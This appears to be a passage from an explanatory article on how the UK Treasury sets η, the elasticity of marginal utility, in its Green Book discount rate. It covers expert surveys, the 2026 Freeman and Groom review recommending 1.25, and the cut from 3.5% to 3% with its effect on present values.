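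Two-thirds of respondents wanted the official values changed, but the median η matched the official value of 1. These results are compatible because the yes-or-no question covered all three parameters together, and the most common complaint was that growth of 2% was too optimistic. The median growth forecast for the next ten years was 1.35%. With the median δ and η, this gives a rate of 1.85%, compared with 2.5% from the official values, with η at 1 in both cases. Government respondents were the most likely to want a change but had a median η of 1, while the invited experts had the highest median η and were evenly split on whether the values needed changing.

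With a median of 1, up to half the answers could still be higher and up to half lower. Several respondents asked for an increase, some to 1.5, while one suggested 0.8. Another thought that η should be higher and growth lower, but that the discount rate was about right because the two changes would roughly cancel out.

The invited experts' median of 1.4 is weak evidence that specialists prefer a higher value. With nine answers, the median is the fifth highest, and its 95% confidence interval runs roughly from the second lowest answer to the second highest. Even if only 40% of all such experts favoured an η above 1, a random group of nine would have a median above 1 about 27% of the time. These nine were not chosen at random, and they may have included people who worked on the earlier surveys. The academics who joined the panels included Drupp and Nesje, who had worked with Freeman and Groom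 on both earlier surveys.

### Is expert opinion evidence about η?

The case for consulting experts is that choosing η takes judgement as well as statistical estimates. Someone has to judge which studies measure the right attitude, whether a constant η is reasonable and what each value implies for policy. Freeman and Groom doubt that surveys of the general public can easily produce such judgements. Drupp and colleagues add that governments already rely on specialists to set discount rates, much as they do to set interest rates. A survey of nearly 200 economists at least gives a broader picture of specialist opinion than a small panel chosen by officials.

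These results are incomplete because about 70% of the economists approached in 2014 gave no numbers. Drupp and colleagues checked for bias by comparing people who replied at different times, following up a random sample of those who had not replied, and separately examining the answers from a panel that had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting.

| Group | Answers on η | Mean | Median |
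|---|---|---|---|
| Replied to the first email | 56 | 1.47 | 1.5 |
| Replied later | 117 | 1.29 | 1.0 |
| Gave answers only when followed up | 8 | 1.23 | 1.0 |
| Members of the US panel | 11 | 1.51 | 1.5 |

If people who need reminders resemble those who never reply, the missing answers are probably closer to 1 than to 1.5. The early and late medians differed by a statistically significant amount, but not when Drupp and colleagues split respondents into equal early and late halves. Non-response is harder to dismiss among the philosophers. Many of them objected to reducing the ethics of future generations to a few parameters, so the ten who gave an η were probably more comfortable with the Ramsey framework than the rest. Nobody can calculate a response rate for the open survey of 2026 because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

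Familiar numbers may also have influenced the answers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Freeman and Groom told respondents at the start of the 2026 survey that the official η was 1. This cannot fully explain the median of 1, since the 2014 questionnaire gave no official value and had the same median. But respondents could have anchored on 1 without being told it, because economists know it as the value that gives logarithmic utility, a standard and mathematically convenient assumption. Higher answers can be anchored too, as when one respondent in 2026 took a value of about 1.4 from American government guidance.

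Experts also disagree about whether choosing these values is an empirical or an ethical question. In the 2026 survey, one government official called the parameter values "an empirical question", while another respondent wrote that "the choice of the first two parameters is ethical", meaning δ and η. If η is a fact about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, expert opinion is mostly second-hand evidence. Its worth depends on the studies the experts have read, and averaging their opinions with those studies counts the same evidence twice. For example, one official who recommended an η of 1.5 in the survey cited Groom and Maddison's UK estimate as the reason.

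If η is an ethical choice, there is no true value for the average answer to approach, and it is unclear why economists' preferences should count more than other citizens'. One economist in the 2014 survey wrote that the profession has "very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number". Freeman and Groom accept that experts can offer evidence and argument but not political authority.

η contains some of both, which makes the reasons behind an expert's answer more useful than the number alone. An η of 1 from someone who has compared tax and life-satisfaction data is evidence about those data. The same answer from someone who prefers a simple formula is not, yet both count equally towards the median.

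## What value does the UK government use, and why was 1 reconsidered?

The official UK value of η was 1 from 2003 until the Treasury revised its guidance on 28 October 2026. The revision cut the main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, after an independent review recommended an η of 1.25. A 3% rate is compatible with either value, so the cut alone does not show that the Treasury now uses 1.25.

### The official value of 1

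The choice of value affects decisions across government because UK departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow HM Treasury's *Green Book* when they propose significant public spending. They also use it to assess new regulations. The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it too.

The rate of 3.5% dates from 2003, as York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* recounts. It applied to the first 30 years of a project, with lower rates after that, and had four ingredients:

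r = δ + ηg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The 2% growth rate was the average for UK consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. L, set at 1%, was an allowance for catastrophic risk, covering the chance that society would collapse, that individuals would die or that a project would become obsolete. The Treasury never specified how much of the 1% belonged to each.

The wealth effect, ηg, therefore made up 2 percentage points of the 3.5% discount rate. The Treasury left it out when discounting health, arguing that an extra year of good health does not lose value as people grow richer. The resulting health rate was 1.5% and did not depend on η.

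HM Treasury kept the value of 1 and the 3.5% discount rate after a 2018 academic review by Freeman, Groom and Spackman, which its *Environmental discount rate review conclusion* mentions. It kept the rate again in February 2026, when its *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* cited Groom and Maddison's research but did not adopt their higher estimate of the elasticity.

Several stakeholders criticised the approach to discounting during a wider review of the Green Book in 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). In December 2025 James Murray, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, appointed Freeman and Groom to review that approach. The Treasury asked them whether δ, η and g were still broadly valid and what evidence had emerged since 2018.

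### The case for 1.25

Freeman and Groom concluded that η most likely lies between 1 and 1.5 for the UK, which puts the official value of 1 at the bottom of the range. They recommended the midpoint, 1.25. The range is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, not a statistical interval. Its upper end is close to the pooled UK estimate of about 1.5, which on its own would support a value higher than 1.25.

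A second reason for reconsidering 1 was consistency. The Green Book already used another elasticity, ε, to calculate welfare weights, and the Treasury had set it at 1.3. The official guidance thus assumed that the value of an extra pound falls faster as income rises when comparing rich and poor people today than when comparing people today with richer people in the future.

A single appraisal could weight the same twofold gap in living standards differently, depending on whether the gap was between two people today or between people today and people in the future. With ε at 1.3, a pound to someone with half another person's income counted for 2^1.3, or 2.46, times as much as a pound to the richer person. If consumption grew at the official 2% a year, people 35 years from now would be twice as rich as people today. But with η at 1, a pound today counted for only twice as much as a pound then,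 leaving aside δ and L.

Freeman and Groom proposed 1.25 for both. The welfare weight in this example would fall slightly, from 2.46 to 2.38, and the ratio between present and future would rise from 2 to 2.38. Using the existing 1.3 for both would have been just as consistent, with a discount rate less than 0.1 percentage points higher than at 1.25. The consistency argument therefore supports a shared value more than it supports 1.25 in particular.

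Aligning the two values would matter more if departments used welfare weights regularly. Freeman and Groom found that departments apply the weights inconsistently, and recommended making them a routine part of appraisal. They wanted the discount rate to reflect only the timing and riskiness of benefits, and welfare weights to account for income differences between regions or groups. A department that ignores the weights would discount gains to richer future people while valuing a pound equally whether it goes to a rich or a poor person today.

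Their third reason is that a value above 1 fits their survey responses and expert opinion. This reason is weaker, because the survey's overall median was 1 and the most common complaint was about growth.

### From 1.25 to a 3% rate

Freeman and Groom left δ at 0.5% and cut g to 1.5%. The new value of g is roughly in line with long-term forecasts by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, and with growth in consumption per person over the past 50 years. They also added a term of −0.5% for rare disasters, such as very deep recessions, which strengthen the case for precautionary saving.

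The Ramsey rule with this extra term gives

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They did not recommend using this figure directly. They regarded the Ramsey rule as a simplified guide whose inputs nobody can measure precisely, and compared its result with other evidence. In June 2026, index-linked gilts (inflation-linked government bonds) offered real yields of 1.7% over ten years, 2.2% over 20 and 30 years, and 2.0% over 40. Their survey and much international guidance also supported a rate of about 2%. They settled on 2% for risk-free benefits.

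The final step was to add 1% for project risk, which kept L at its old value but changed its meaning. Most public projects, such as roads, deliver larger benefits when the economy is doing well, which is when people need them least. This makes them worth less than projects with the same average benefits but no such link to the economy. Freeman and Groom could justify a premium of 0.5% from a model of social welfare and 1.9% from financial markets, while survey answers were close to 1%.

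| Component | Guidance before October 2026 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Wealth effect (ηg) | 2% | 1.875% |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Ramsey rule result, before L | 2.5% | 1.875% |
| After comparison with other evidence | 2.5% | 2% |
| L | 1% | 1% |
| Discount rate for the first 30 years | 3.5% | 3% |

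Projects that work like insurance for society, such as preparing for a pandemic, would get a rate of 1.5% instead. Their benefits are largest in bad times, so Freeman and Groom replaced the 1% premium with a reduction of 0.5%.

For standard projects, the yearly discount rate would fall to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75, mainly because growth could settle at a lower level. Many survey respondents expected growth to fall gradually from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. That decline alone would reduce the wealth effect by 0.625 percentage points with η at 1.25, compared with 0.5 points at η = 1.

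### Why the rate fell although η rose

The recommended rise in η made the overall cut smaller. Lowering the growth rate from 2% to 1.5% while η stays at 1 reduces the wealth effect by 0.5 percentage points. Raising η from 1 to 1.25 then adds back 0.375 points, so the wealth effect falls by only 0.125 points, from 2% to 1.875%.

Rounding the result up from 1.875% to 2% then cancels that small reduction, so the drop from 3.5% to 3% equals the new disaster term. A reader who saw only the lower rate could easily conclude that Freeman and Groom had become less averse to inequality between generations, when they had become more averse.

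The choice of η within their plausible range still affects the discount rate. In their formula, the 0.5% for pure time preference and the −0.5% for disasters cancel out, leaving a rate of 1.5% times η. An η of 1 gives 1.5%, and an η of 1.5 gives 2.25%. η would have to be about 1.33 to give 2% without rounding.

These figures hold the disaster term fixed, which overstates the effect of η. A higher η makes an extra pound more valuable after a disaster, so the disaster term should grow with it. Suppose that each year there is a probability p of a lasting fall in consumption by a share b, on top of ordinary growth. The possibility lowers the discount rate by roughly

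p · ((1 − b)^(−η) − 1)

At η = 1.25, a yearly probability of 0.9% and a fall of 30% give a reduction of about 0.5 percentage points, the size Freeman and Groom recommended. These inputs are illustrative, and other combinations would produce the same reduction.

| η | Rate with the disaster term fixed at −0.5% | Disaster term in this example | Rate with that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50% | −0.39% | 1.61% |
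| 1.25 | 1.875% | −0.51% | 1.87% |
| 1.5 | 2.25% | −0.64% | 2.11% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks from 0.75 points to 0.5. With rarer but deeper disasters it would shrink further.

η is also not the most uncertain part of the calculation. Freeman and Groom considered growth of 1% to 1.75% plausible, and a disaster term anywhere from −1% to zero. With the other inputs at their recommended values, the range for growth moves the rate by 0.94 points and the range for disasters by a full point. Combining the lowest plausible values of everything, including a δ of zero, gives a rate of 0%. Combining the highest gives 3.1%. This is a good argument for checking the formula against bond yields and other evidence, but it also means that the recommended 2% depends less on η = 1.25 than the tidy sum suggests.

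Despite this uncertainty, Freeman and Groom advised against testing projects at alternative discount rates. They argued that the Treasury should state one best view of social welfare for each horizon and level of risk. For projects that affect later generations, they wanted departments to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people could debate fairness separately. But Acland and Greenberg suggest testing results at values of η above and below the central one. A single rate makes projects easier to compare and leaves departments less room to pick a convenient number, but it hides cases in which a project passes at an η of 1 and fails at 1.5.

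### What the Treasury adopted

WDEZ, an American radio station, reported that the Treasury announced the cut to 3% in early September 2026 and promised a full response with the Budget. The Treasury published its response on 28 October and updated its discounting guidance the same day, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new rate in his Budget statement.

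Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, the University of York (2026) reported. They also committed to reviewing the discount rate every five years. Neither these totals nor the headline rate identifies the η behind the new guidance. The Treasury could reach 3% by following the review, with η at 1.25, a disaster term and some rounding. It could also keep η at 1, lower growth to 1.5% and leave everything else in the old formula alone:

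0.5% + 1 × 1.5% + 1% = 3%

The two routes would lead to different discount rates if a later review changed the growth forecast. Freeman and Groom expect the five-yearly reviews to concentrate on growth. If the forecast rose by half a percentage point, the discount rate would rise by 0.625 points with η at 1.25, but by 0.5 points with η at 1. The value of η would also have affected welfare weights if the Treasury had accepted the proposal to use the same value for them as for discounting.

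### What the change does to present values

The table shows what £1 million due in 30 years is worth today at each of these rates. The two middle rows change only η in the old formula.

| Assumptions | Discount rate | Value today of £1 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Old official rate, η = 1 | 3.5% | £356,000 |
| Old formula with η = 1.25 | 4.0% | £308,000 |
| Old formula with η = 1.5 | 4.5% | £267,000 |
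| New official rate | 3.0% | £412,000 |

The new rate makes the benefit worth about 16% more than before. If the Treasury had instead adopted the UK estimate of 1.5 in 2018 and changed nothing else, the benefit would have been worth a quarter less. This helps to explain why the review considered η together with growth and risk, as Groom and Maddison had advised.

A lower rate gives more weight to distant costs as well as distant benefits. An early example is the UK's agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, under which Britain makes payments for 99 years. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran answered a written question about how the new discount rate would affect the total cost, saying that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and only their present value had changed.

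If Britain paid exactly that amount every year and the discount rate stayed constant, the 99 payments would have a present value of about £2.8 billion at 3.5% and £3.2 billion at 3%. The actual figures differ because the payments vary over time and the official rate falls after 30 years, but the lower rate still makes the agreement look more expensive, even though Britain owes no more than before.

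### An American comparison

The US government has also used a value above 1, for a different purpose. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget included an η of 1.4 in a revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. Agencies could use it to give more weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes, so it is closer to the Green Book's ε. The circular's main discount rate of 2% came from government bond yields, not the Ramsey rule. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

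### Shared authorship

Groom co-wrote the UK estimate, the large survey of economists and the 2026 review, and Freeman co-wrote the survey and the review. Both also worked on the 2018 report. The review was independent of the Treasury, which did not control its conclusions, but Groom and Freeman already had a stake in the subject.

Agreement between these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. The same researchers may carry assumptions from one work to the next about which methods to trust, how to phrase a question or whether the Ramsey rule is the right framework. An outside reviewer might have given the UK estimate less weight, or rejected 1.5 as the upper limit of the plausible range.

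The overlap does not show bias towards any particular number. The recommended value of 1.25 matches neither Groom's own UK estimate of about 1.5 nor the median of 1 in the survey he and Freeman helped to run. The underlying evidence also came largely from other people, since the estimate used official tax records and the survey collected answers from 173 economists. Freeman and Groom also consulted panels of outside academics, both while gathering evidence and when reaching their conclusions. The best checks on their range are studies by researchers outside this group, such as Layard and colleagues' estimate of 1.26 from life-satisfaction surveys and Acland and Greenberg's average of 1.61.
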